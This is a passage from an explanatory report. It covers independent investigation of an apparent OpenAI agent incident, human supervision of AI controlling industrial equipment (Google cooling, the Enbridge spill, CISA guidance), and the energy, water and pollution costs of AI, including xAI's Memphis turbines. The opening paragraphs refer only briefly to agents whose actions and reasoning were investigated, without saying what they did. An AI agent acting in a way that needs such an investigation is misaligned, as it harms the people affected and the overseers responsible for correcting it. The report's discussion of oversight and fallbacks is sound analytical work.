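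Outside evaluators can check whether a company has met those conditions. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited them back to clear up questions about the data and later gave them a more complete dataset, which they say greatly strengthened their findings.

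The arrangement also had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The evaluators' scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, so they could not judge whether the repairs would work. They took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that while drafting the report they considered how it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions. By contrast, the investigators who examined Uber's crash in Tempe worked for a government agency and publicly criticized how the company supervised its drivers.

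According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to be more thorough. It proposes that independent researchers establish which safeguards were active, trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts.

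Evaluators who already work inside a company could start sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators would rarely be fast enough to stop an agent themselves, but they could do more about slow human decisions, such as the one on 27 June or the four-week wait before OpenAI contacted Australia. To do so, they would need to see alerts when the staff do and be allowed to report a serious incident without the company's permission.

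## Supervising AI that runs equipment affecting air, water and land

An operator can usually stop a coding agent by ending its program. But when software runs a pump or a boiler, something else has to control the physical process after the program ends. A building keeps warming up after its cooling software stops, and a chemical reactor may keep producing heat. Supervisors of this kind of AI therefore need a way to run the equipment safely without it.

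### What the software decides and what people keep

Engineers use the term operational technology for computers that measure or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote guidance on using AI in these systems with eight partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Europe. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment:

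| Level | What it includes | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train models |
| Local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping a known safe state |
| Supervision of one process | Control-room screens and alarms | Detecting early signs of a fault |
| Supervision of the whole site | Production and maintenance records | Predicting repairs, recommending actions to operators |
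| Business networks | Office computers | Improving workflows, analysing exported data |

In most of these uses, the AI only provides advice. Predictive models are typically used at the levels close to the equipment, while language models are mostly used in the offices, possibly on data copied from the plant.

The division of work between software and people varies by field. CISA mentions power-grid equipment with built-in models that predict changes in the grid's frequency, which operators have to keep almost constant. In 2026, the head of the UN Environment Programme's climate division said AI was already helping to balance India's grid as it takes on more renewable energy, according to The Siasat Daily's *AI could be climate savior or climate threat, says UNEP*. This help could range from forecasting to direct control. People in grid control rooms generally still decide how to respond to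 a shortage, while automatic relays disconnect a faulty line long before anyone could react.

A waterworks can use a model to predict how much coagulant (a chemical that makes dirt clump together) to add to the incoming water. Operators can approve each dose or let the software adjust it within a range. Either way, they need to keep testing the treated water, because they can't rely on the model's output to reveal a wrong prediction.

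In early 2022, an AI system from the Japanese company Yokogawa directly controlled part of a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days. Staff had previously operated the valves by hand because conventional automatic systems couldn't control them.

John Deere's See & Spray machines use cameras to find weeds and open individual nozzles over them. The farmer chooses the herbicide and the detection sensitivity, but can't approve each spray while the machine is moving. They can walk the field afterwards and change the settings, but this protects fields sprayed later more than the one already sprayed.

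### Google's cooling system, step by step

From 2016, an AI system at Google's data centres recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and data-centre managers decided whether to use them. The operators told the system's developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In 2018, Google let the system make the changes itself.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how the system worked at that time:

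1. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling system.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use.
3. The software discarded settings if it had low confidence in them or if they broke limits that the operators had defined.
4. It chose the remaining settings that would use the least energy and sent them to the data centre.
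5. A local control system checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

Software that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. An operator who had to approve every one would probably soon stop giving them much thought, as people do with a coding agent's prompts. Google's operators instead set limits in advance on what the software could do, which let them think carefully about each limit once.

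The local check protects against failures in the cloud software or the connection to it, but it can only enforce limits that somebody has written down. The software was designed to minimise energy use, and a building can often be cooled with less electricity by evaporating more water. If nobody sets a limit on water, such a system could save electricity by taking more water from a local river without breaking any rule. Operators therefore need to list the environmental effects they care about as well as the temperatures the servers can tolerate.

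Operators could switch from AI control to the site's ordinary rules at any time, and their commands overrode the software's. If the AI system broke a safety limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Both changeovers were gradual so that the equipment didn't suddenly change speed.

This fallback avoids one of the problems Bainbridge described. Conventional automation could run the chillers, so the operator didn't have to start adjusting them by hand after months of watching. But the fallback works only while somebody maintains its rules. If a company adds new chillers and updates only the AI system, the fallback may no longer suit the building.

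Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately kept the software within a narrower range, giving up some energy savings for safety. When the software controlled the cooling system directly, the system used about 12% less energy for the same amount of cooling at launch and about 30% less after nine months. The earlier recommendations had saved around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). These are the company's figures and may not use the same baseline, so the difference is only a rough guide to the savings lost to the restrictions.

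Google later worked with Trane, a cooling equipment maker, to adapt the approach to commercial buildings. In live tests at two sites, the software cut energy use by roughly 9% and 13%. Gao also co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial cooling. Such a system can be harder to supervise in a commercial building than in a Google data centre, because the building may not have expert operators on site who know what the software is supposed to do.

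### The Enbridge oil spill

In July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, and control room staff didn't realise for more than 17 hours. Enbridge used conventional automation, not AI. Its software compared measurements along the line and raised an alarm when less oil seemed to be coming out than going in. The case is still relevant to supervising AI because the alarms worked but staff misread them.

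NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) gives the following sequence:

| Time | Signs of a leak | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe bursts during a planned shutdown, and three alarms appear almost at once | The operator in Edmonton, Canada, finishes the shutdown |
| By 6:03 p.m. | A severe leak alarm appears | An analyst blames a vapour bubble in the pipe |
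| 9:25 p.m. | A resident reports a very strong smell to the emergency services | Firefighters look for a gas leak and find none |
| 26 July, 4:04 to 5:03 a.m. | Leak alarms return, and there is almost no pressure beyond Marshall | A new shift restarts the line and pumps for an hour |
| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | More leak alarms appear | The same shift tries again |
| 10:16 a.m. | Staff discuss the pressure drop | A regional manager sees no need to send someone to look |
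| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company's employee reports oil in a creek | Staff start closing valves within a minute |

The pipeline released about 843,000 gallons of oil, which spread into Talmadge Creek and the Kalamazoo River. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report. The two restarts released 81% of the oil, after people had seen the first alarms and decided they were harmless.

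#### Why the staff misread the alarms

The harmless explanation was column separation, in which oil doesn't completely fill the pipe and a bubble of vapour forms. It produces many of the same readings as a leak. Staff saw it fairly often when they started or stopped a line, but few of them had ever dealt with a rupture, so it was natural to assume a bubble.

But evidence against a bubble was available from the start. Such bubbles usually form where a pipeline changes height, and the ground around Marshall is fairly flat. Leak alarms on this line were also rare. By the end of the first restart, the operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, but the terminal at the other end had received only 71,062 gallons. He told a colleague at the terminal that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

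Enbridge had given the operator the power to stop the line without fear of repercussions, but in practice everyone deferred to the analyst, whose job was to judge whether the leak alarms were valid. He went beyond that job when he explained what had caused the alarms and proposed restarting the line with more pumping power. The on-call supervisor, who lacked the technical knowledge to question him, told the shift to try again. The terminal operator said he had also raised the possibility of a leak, but the analyst dismissed it.

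The analyst had some reason to doubt his software's alarms. During the first restart, he noticed that the software hadn't been set up to account for valves Enbridge had closed at one pumping station for an inspection. But that didn't explain why the ordinary pressure gauge at Marshall read zero, and the staff still gave the analyst's interpretation more weight than the gauge.

The leak alarm had also cleared by itself within minutes on the first evening, because the oil had stopped flowing and left the software no imbalance to measure. The operators were no longer concerned once it cleared. Two hours later they handed over to the next shift, whose operator and shift lead both said nobody had told them about the alarms.

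Staff then treated the lack of phone calls as evidence that there was no leak. The regional manager said that in such good weather somebody would notice a rupture and smell it. People had noticed and had been calling the emergency services since the previous evening, but nobody in the control room contacted anyone in Marshall to ask. The firefighters made a similar mistake when they looked for gas with an instrument that would probably have detected the oil only at very close range, and left when they found nothing.

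#### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge already had a rule that could have prevented most of the damage. After a 1991 spill in Minnesota, it told staff to shut down a line if they couldn't resolve this kind of problem within ten minutes. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. During the first restart, the shift found and used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time.

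Stopping the first restart after ten minutes and not trying again would have limited the extra oil to about 75,000 gallons at the average pumping rate, instead of 683,000. The rule was sound, but it depended on people who believed they had a good reason to break it. An interlock that stopped the pumps if the pressure hadn't recovered within ten minutes would have removed that choice. It would also have interrupted some harmless restarts, since a large vapour bubble can take longer than that to fill, but delayed deliveries seem minor compared with a spill of this size.

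The NTSB wanted Enbridge to train its control-room staff together, twice a year, in recognising and responding to emergencies. Until then, Enbridge had mostly trained operators one at a time, with instructors playing the parts of their colleagues. Investigators also criticised procedures that didn't always require staff to rule out a leak before assuming a bubble. The order matters because mistaking a leak for a bubble can put hundreds of thousands of gallons of oil into a river, while the opposite mistake only delays some deliveries.

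AI might have produced a more accurate alarm than Enbridge's software, but that wouldn't necessarily have changed the outcome, because the staff explained away a dozen or more correct signals from several kinds of instrument. If a model had given an 80% probability of a leak, the same people would still have debated whether it was a false alarm. Operators would need to know beforehand what they must do at that probability.

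### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

CISA's guidance addresses several weaknesses that the Enbridge case exposed. It advises operators to learn how often an AI system will miss faults and raise false alarms, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults they expect. It also recommends training staff to check the software against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, which at Marshall would have meant asking someone to inspect the pipeline in person.

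CISA's guidance treats AI that advises staff differently from AI that changes the controls directly. Staff can put advice through the plant's existing process for approving changes. CISA urges more caution with direct control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It advises companies to limit how much the software controls without a person in the loop, and to add points where somebody can step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or disagrees with another sensor.

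CISA cites slow responses from AI systems as one reason to keep a person involved, but a person adds further delay, which weakens that reason. A conventional controller should operate a valve that must close within half a second, while the AI system and the operator handle slower decisions, such as how much the plant should produce that afternoon.

The guidance is unusually firm that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can invent plausible but false information. An engineer could still use one to search maintenance manuals. It is less clear whether a model should summarise the night's alarms for the incoming shift. The shift lead would still make the decisions, but a summary that left out one severe alarm could have the same effect as Enbridge's incomplete handover.

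Operators also need to know when to stop relying on the AI system. CISA wants them to set thresholds in advance for returning to conventional systems, and to cover the AI failing or being bypassed in their emergency plans. A threshold might be a prediction error that stays above 5% for an hour. Without one, staff have to decide during a problem whether the software is bad enough to switch off, and each may wait for someone else to say so.

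The software shouldn't give attackers a new way to reach the equipment. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system, but the system has no standing connection back into the plant. A company that follows this advice can still use AI to predict when a pump will fail, but somebody at the plant has to act on the prediction. Google's 2018 design needed constant communication between the cloud and the cooling equipment, so it relied much more on the local checks. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so CISA also suggests that buyers ask suppliers for a way to turn off AI features.

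One of CISA's examples shows how to use these principles to make a decision. A fictional company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it sets targets such as 25% less downtime, and requires false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for staff to act on them. It also considers what happens if the software is wrong, which is mainly that somebody replaces a part too early. An error with a discharge valve would be much worse, so a company that used the same method there might reasonably decide against using AI.

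The guidance is voluntary and includes no measurements of how well its recommendations work. According to the guidance, nobody yet knows whether the tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use. Many of its recommendations have the advantage of being established engineering practice. Factories and power stations have relied on fallbacks and independent limits for decades.

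### Verifying methane leaks from space

Environmental authorities also use AI to find pollution from other people's equipment. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which searches data from more than 30 satellites for large releases of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. AI models flag possible plumes, analysts check them, and UNEP then notifies the government or company responsible.

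In its July 2026 report, *Spotlighting Opportunity*, UNEP argues that AI finds patterns in historical data but lacks the understanding of context that a decision requires (quoted in Jamaica Gleaner, *Human in the loop*, 2026). For critical problems at a particular site, UNEP therefore wants a person to verify the output before anyone acts on it. At least two analysts review each AI detection independently.

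The argument fits this task well. A mistaken notice could send a company looking for a leak that doesn't exist and make it less likely to respond to the next one. An analyst's review also needn't delay the repair much compared with the weeks a methane leak may last. The same rule can't apply to site-specific decisions that software has to make within seconds.

According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI let analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, and the AI-assisted process had identified 80% to 85% of the confirmed releases before experts reviewed them. Because it had not identified the other 15% to 20%, analysts have good reason to keep searching the images themselves. UNEP uses the releases that analysts find without an AI flag to improve the models.

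UNEP runs the system it praises, and the 80% to 85% figure includes only releases that somebody eventually found. A test with known gas releases would give a better estimate of how many releases both the software and the analysts miss.

At first, however, recipients ignored most of the alerts. An earlier report, The Standard's *Data-driven action key in reducing methane emissions*, says that UNEP had sent over 3,500 alerts to 33 countries and that the response rate had risen from 1% to 12% in a year. The UN secretary-general has called for a rate of 80%, which only ten countries had reached when UNEP announced an expansion of the system. By July 2026, the alerts had helped reduce leaks in more than 40 cases. At this stage, persuading operators to respond would probably prevent more pollution than improving the detection rate.

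### AI in environmental permits

Officials can also use AI before a plant exists, when they decide what a company may build or discharge. In the US, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has developed PermitAI, a set of tools for tasks such as searching earlier environmental reviews and sorting public comments.

An official working on a permit usually has weeks or months, so unnoticed errors are a greater risk than slow reactions. Suppose software summarises 10,000 public comments on a proposed quarry and leaves out one from a farmer who says that the developer's map omits a spring. Nothing in the summary will show that a comment is missing, and an official who checks the summary against the developer's documents will find no discrepancy.

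To catch this, somebody has to read a sample of the original comments and compare the map with the land. The official should also be able to trace each factual claim in the AI's draft to a document or measurement, as with a coding agent's assumptions. UNEP's argument about local context is especially relevant because the missing fact may not be in any data the software has seen.

A mistake in a permit can also weaken later monitoring. If the permit sets the discharge limit too high, the plant can pollute the spring even when the operator stays within the limit and every alarm works properly. The regulator can reduce this risk by requiring measurements in the surrounding water and reserving the right to reopen the permit if the results contradict the original assessment.

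## Measuring and limiting the energy, water and pollution of running AI

A person reviewing an AI model's answers can't see the electricity, cooling water and exhaust fumes involved in producing them, so these need to be measured separately, much as a regulator can require a quarry to measure the water around it.

### How large the costs are

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the 2025 total at 485 TWh, 17% more than in 2024.

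Projections for 2030 have risen slightly. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) gave a base case of about 945 TWh, and the 2026 update gave 950 TWh. IEA's newest annual outlook gives 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The outlook uses a scenario based on governments' stated policies, so the figures may not be strictly comparable.

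AI's share is harder to establish, because data centres also store files, stream videos and host websites. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that servers built for AI will account for 31% of the 565 TWh that data centres use in 2026, or about 175 TWh. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and expects their consumption to triple by 2030.

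These totals are estimates, even for past years, because nobody meters every data centre. Analysts work from sources such as server shipments and data on individual facilities. Gartner puts data-centre electricity use in 2025 at 447 TWh, 38 TWh below the IEA's figure.

| Cost | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | Estimate |
| Electricity for all data centres, 2030 | 945 to 1,000 TWh | Projections |
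| Electricity for AI servers, 2026 | About 175 TWh | Calculated from a forecast |
| Carbon dioxide from data centres, 2035 | About 350 million tonnes | Projection |
| On-site gas power for data centres, 2030 | 15 to 27 gigawatts | Projection |
| Electricity for a typical Google chat prompt, 2025 | 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) | Measured |
| Cooling water for the same prompt | 0.26 millilitres | Calculated from measured energy |
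| Electricity for one task given to a coding agent | About 150 Wh | Estimated from text processed |

The 350 million tonnes would be about 2% of the emissions from generating electricity worldwide. But a global total is a poor measure of local harm, because one data centre can make a town's wells run low or its air unhealthy while hardly changing that total.

Making chips and servers takes energy and materials, but none of the per-task energy estimates that Bahi collected includes manufacturing.

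### Google's measurement of a chat prompt

The most detailed measurement from a large AI company is by Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. Google's researchers identified every model behind the Gemini chat app, including small ones that rank answers or route prompts. They recorded the power drawn by the machines running those models, added the facility's overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts. For text prompts in May 2025, the result was 0.24 Wh:

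| Part of the system | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| Accelerators, the chips that run the model | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |

A television uses that much in about nine seconds. The figure leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device.

Google calls 0.24 Wh the energy of the median prompt, which can mislead because the figure is one model's average. The researchers ranked the models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. They chose this method because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average across all prompts. The method makes sense for describing typical use, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably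 understate Google's total, because the most demanding prompts would hardly count.

The researchers calculated carbon and water from the energy figure. For carbon, they used 94 grams per kilowatt-hour (kWh), a figure lowered to account for the clean electricity Google buys. Adding a small amount, mainly for hardware, gave 0.03 grams per prompt. The grids that supply Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kWh. Using that figure would give about 0.09 grams per prompt, nearly three times as much.

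The water estimate is the energy that reached the computers multiplied by 1.15 litres per kWh, the average amount that evaporated at Google's data centres. It excludes water that power stations use and doesn't account for where the water came from, although a litre matters more in a dry valley than beside a large lake.

Google measured its own product, and only for text prompts. The measurement is also more than a year old, and Google reported that energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in the year before it. Still, Google disclosed its method and what it counted, whereas OpenAI's chief executive gave an average of 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query without explaining what that included.

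### Energy use by long-running agents

Bahi's database contains 134 published estimates for different uses of AI. For each task, he adjusted the figures to cover similar parts of the system and took the middle value of a selected group:

| Task | Typical energy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63 to 13 |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 1.1 to 34 |
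| One short video | 124 Wh | 4.3 to 944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60 to 290 |

An agent's task uses about 440 times as much energy as a short chat answer, according to an estimate based on one heavy user's records. That user, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, analysed eight weeks of his own Claude Code use in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. He had typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 requests to the model and about 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that they used 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh.

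The model wrote only about 0.4% of the tokens. About 96% were cache reads, in which the model reuses stored results from earlier text. The model must take in the session so far at each new step, so a long session can use a lot of energy even if the agent writes little.

The token counts are precise, but the conversion to energy is imprecise because Anthropic doesn't publish the energy used per token. Hausfather used other people's estimates instead. He assumed that a cached token takes 10% as much energy as a new one, because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it, and he tested values from 1% to 25%. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, since it also reflects what customers will pay.

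Claude also double-counted the tokens in its first analysis because the records were stored twice. Hausfather noticed only because the numbers seemed too high. Anyone who meters agents from their logs should first check the software on a short session with a known number of tokens.

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated that his median session used about 41 Wh, compared with around 600 Wh for Hausfather's. Most of the gap comes from how much work they gave their agents. Hausfather's sessions processed about ten million tokens and Couch's fewer than 600,000, while energy per token was similar, at roughly 60 Wh per million tokens for Hausfather and 70 for Couch.

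Researchers have run agents on computers they control and metered the energy use directly. *AgentStop* (2026) found that a failed programming task wasted 3.0 Wh on average, while a failed attempt at a question that required searching the web wasted 0.35 Wh. The agents used small models that can run on consumer devices, so the 3 Wh figure can't replace the estimate for a much larger commercial model. According to Bahi, no provider has published energy measurements for its most advanced agents.

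### Why published figures differ

Bahi's database contains 33 estimates of the energy used for a short chat answer, ranging from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh. The lowest is for a small open model, and the highest is a 2023 estimate based on early assumptions about ChatGPT. Five estimates for the standard model in a major chat service, or for a similar system, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing estimates that cover different models or use different assumptions.

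Some studies count only the accelerators, while others include the rest of the computer, idle machines and cooling. Only seven of the 132 estimates with an energy value cover all four. Google's own figure fell from 0.24 Wh to 0.10 Wh when its researchers counted only accelerators in the most efficient tenth of its data centres.

Scaling up the narrow figure doesn't fully close that gap. In Google's full measurement, total energy was 1.72 times the accelerators' energy, but multiplying 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives only 0.17 Wh, partly because the narrow figure comes from busier machines. A machine serving many prompts at once uses less energy per prompt because the prompts share its power. A laboratory test at full load can therefore show much lower energy use per prompt than a real service that has to keep spare capacity for busy periods.

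Only 22 of the 134 estimates are direct measurements, and 98 come from models that combine assumptions about hardware, speed and use. One modelling study supplied 91 estimates, including nine of the ten used to calculate the figure for reasoning. If that study assumed too much power for each machine, most of the reasoning estimates would be too high.

Water figures vary even more. The AI company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, more than 170 times Google's figure. Mistral used a life-cycle analysis, which normally also counts water used to make hardware and generate electricity. The two companies also ran different models in different places, so these figures can't be used to compare how efficiently they cool their data centres.

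### A worked example

In an illustrative job, eight accelerators each use 1 kilowatt for ten hours. The data centre has an overhead factor of 1.2, so it draws 1.2 kWh for every 1 kWh its computers use. Each kWh causes 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide. Water use is Google's figure of 1.15 litres per kWh, applied, as Google does, to the computers' energy before overhead.

- Energy for the computers: 8 × 1 × 10 = 80 kWh
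- Energy including overhead: 80 × 1.2 = 96 kWh
- Carbon dioxide: 96 × 0.4 = about 38 kg
- Cooling water: 80 × 1.15 = 92 litres

If the 1 kilowatt covers only the accelerators, the engineer has to add the processors and memory. In the proportions Google measured, that raises the total to about 137 kWh, 55 kg of carbon dioxide and 131 litres of water. An automated check that needs 20% more computing, as OpenAI estimates for its own monitoring, would raise the original 96 kWh to about 115 kWh.

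Reducing water use can increase electricity use. If the data centre switched to air cooling, the 92 litres of water might fall close to zero, but an overhead factor of 1.3 instead of 1.2 would raise electricity use to 104 kWh. That could be a good trade in a desert with plenty of solar power, but a poor one where water is plentiful and the grid runs on coal.

### Job budgets and stop rules

Different people control different parts of that calculation, and each needs a different reading:

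| Who can act | What they can change | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Choice of model, number of agents, length of a job | Energy or tokens per job |
| Scheduling team | When and where a job runs | Hourly carbon intensity of each grid |
| Executive | Site, cooling and power source | Yearly energy, water and emissions at each site |
| Regulator or residents | Permits, limits and lawsuits | Emissions from the site and air quality nearby |

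An engineer can give every job a budget, a limit on tokens, time or energy that automatically stops the job when reached. Suppose the job in the example should finish overnight on Friday but gets stuck at the start, repeating the same step. If nobody checks it until Monday morning, 63 hours later, it will have used about 605 kWh and caused 242 kg of carbon dioxide emissions. A budget of 120 kWh would have stopped it after 12.5 hours.

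The stop has to be automatic because energy use is hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested whether agents could forecast how many tokens they would use on programming tasks. Their forecasts correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use, and people's ratings of difficulty were also a poor guide. An engineer will probably do better by basing the limit on past jobs, for example by setting it at a level that 95% of successful runs stay under. The agent should save its work before stopping so that a useful job can resume where it left off.

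A limit on the number of steps needs particular care. If every step adds *k* tokens to an agent's record and the agent rereads the whole record each time, the total number of reread tokens after *n* steps is

k × n × (n − 1) / 2

An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step and rereads its record each time will reread 9.9 million tokens over 100 steps and 39.8 million over 200. At Couch's estimate of 39 Wh per million cached tokens, this rereading would use about 390 Wh and 1,550 Wh, so doubling the session's length roughly quadruples the energy used for rereading. Replacing the old record with a short summary can avoid much of the increase, though the summary might leave out something the agent needs.

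A cap on a run's total energy use stops runaway jobs but not ordinary failures. *AgentStop* found that successful and failed programming runs used similar amounts of energy until about step 12, and that nearly 60% of the energy went on the first ten steps. Ending every failing run at step ten would therefore save only a little over 40%. To save more, software has to recognise failure earlier, from something other than energy use. Such software will also stop some runs that would have succeeded, and repeating them can cancel the saving.

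Engineers can also save energy by choosing simpler setups and smaller models. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared setups of different complexity on software tasks. The simplest setup, which had no agent, used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the multi-agent setup never did. The Climate Brink suggests that small models use perhaps a fifth to a seventh as much energy per token as the largest ones.

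The best measure is energy per successful result. Suppose a large model uses 100 Wh per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a small one uses 20 Wh and succeeds 10% of the time. Repeating a task until it succeeds would take an average of 125 Wh with the large model and 200 Wh with the small one. These figures don't include the time people spend rejecting bad results.

### Choosing when and where a job runs

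A grid's carbon intensity (the carbon dioxide emitted per kWh) changes through the day as the sun sets, the wind drops and power stations start up. Carbon-aware scheduling moves flexible jobs to cleaner hours or grids. If the 96 kWh job ran where the intensity was 0.1 kg per kWh instead of 0.4, its calculated emissions would fall from 38 kg to about 10 kg, though it would use the same amount of electricity.

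*AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents by multiplying their energy use by the grid's current carbon intensity. It estimates the energy use from another study's figure of 33.8 Wh for a long GPT-5 prompt with a lot of reasoning, using the service's prices to help divide that energy between input and output text. A scheduler can still compare two places using a rough energy figure, because the same error affects both, but the estimated carbon savings in kilograms are much less certain.

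Even the comparison can be wrong if it uses a grid's average carbon intensity. Suppose a region's wind farms are already producing all they can, and a gas plant increases its output when a new job starts. The average may be low even though gas supplies the extra electricity. The scheduler needs data on which power station will increase its output for the job, which is harder to get than the average.

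A company can postpone a batch of software tests until morning, but not an answer to a customer. Keeping accelerators idle while waiting for wind power wastes money and some electricity, so scheduling works best if other work can fill the gap. Most customers can't do any of this themselves because they don't choose the data centre. Hausfather had to use the US average carbon intensity of electricity because Anthropic doesn't disclose where its data centres are or what powers them.

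### Choosing a site and a power source

Executives make the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as where to build a data centre that may operate for decades. AI-controlled cooling can reduce the site's energy overhead, but it can't make the local grid cleaner. The Climate Brink calculates that running the same agents on largely clean power would cut their carbon footprint by roughly 90%, more than an engineer is likely to save by trimming prompts.

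Buying clean electricity doesn't always reduce total emissions. A contract that pays for a new wind farm adds clean power to the grid. Buying the output of an old hydroelectric dam lowers the company's reported emissions, but other customers may use more gas power as a result. Executives should therefore look at both emissions figures that Google's researchers distinguish, one that credits clean electricity purchases and one that reflects the grids where the computers run.

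Some companies have chosen to build gas power plants on site because a grid connection takes too long. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can currently support at peak times, according to Asianet Newsable. The IEA calculates that on-site gas plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand to be reliable, and questions whether they save time, since gas turbines are in short supply. Only about a fifth of such projects in the US had begun clearing land or building.

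Burning gas on site also releases exhaust near people's homes. A carbon figure doesn't show this, because a kilogram of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is released. Nitrogen oxides and fine particles mainly harm people nearby, so the site needs measurements of both in addition to carbon.

Google says that new data centres in places with severe water shortages will normally use air cooling. It uses water elsewhere because that reduces the electricity needed for cooling. The right choice for each site depends on the local water supply as well as the electricity grid, so a company-wide average can't show which method suits it.

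### The gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data centres

In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, drew attention to pollution from Colossus 1, the first data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The charity published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. Thermal images showed heat coming from most of the turbines. xAI later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

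A thermal camera can show that a turbine is running but not how much pollution it emits. Residents and regulators could still use it to compare the number of running turbines with the number in the application.

The same dispute then arose over a second data centre, Colossus 2, whose turbines are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. On 14 April 2026, the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI, now a subsidiary of SpaceX, under the federal Clean Air Act. According to the complaint, at least 27 turbines lacked the required air permits. By October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

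State regulators had told xAI that it needed no permits because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile". Each sits on a trailer and is allowed to run for up to 12 months. The regulators still say the turbines comply with state rules, and have let xAI run some of them for another five months because its permanent turbines, which have permits, are late.

The US Justice Department joined the case and tried to end it, arguing that the data centre was important to national security and that the government could dismiss such lawsuits. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October, she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

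The lawsuit can therefore continue, but the court has not finally decided whether xAI broke the law or ruled on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case proceeds. In August, xAI said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

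The NAACP estimated in its complaint that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. A later estimate, made as the site grew, was more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides. These figures are the plaintiffs' estimates of potential emissions, not measurements.

A permit would help replace estimates of the turbines' emissions with monitoring data. Operating permits under the Clean Air Act normally require a plant to monitor its emissions and report at least every six months. The dispute over whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile therefore affects what residents can learn as well as what xAI may emit. Residents can measure the air themselves, but they would struggle to separate the turbines' exhaust from pollution from nearby roads and factories.

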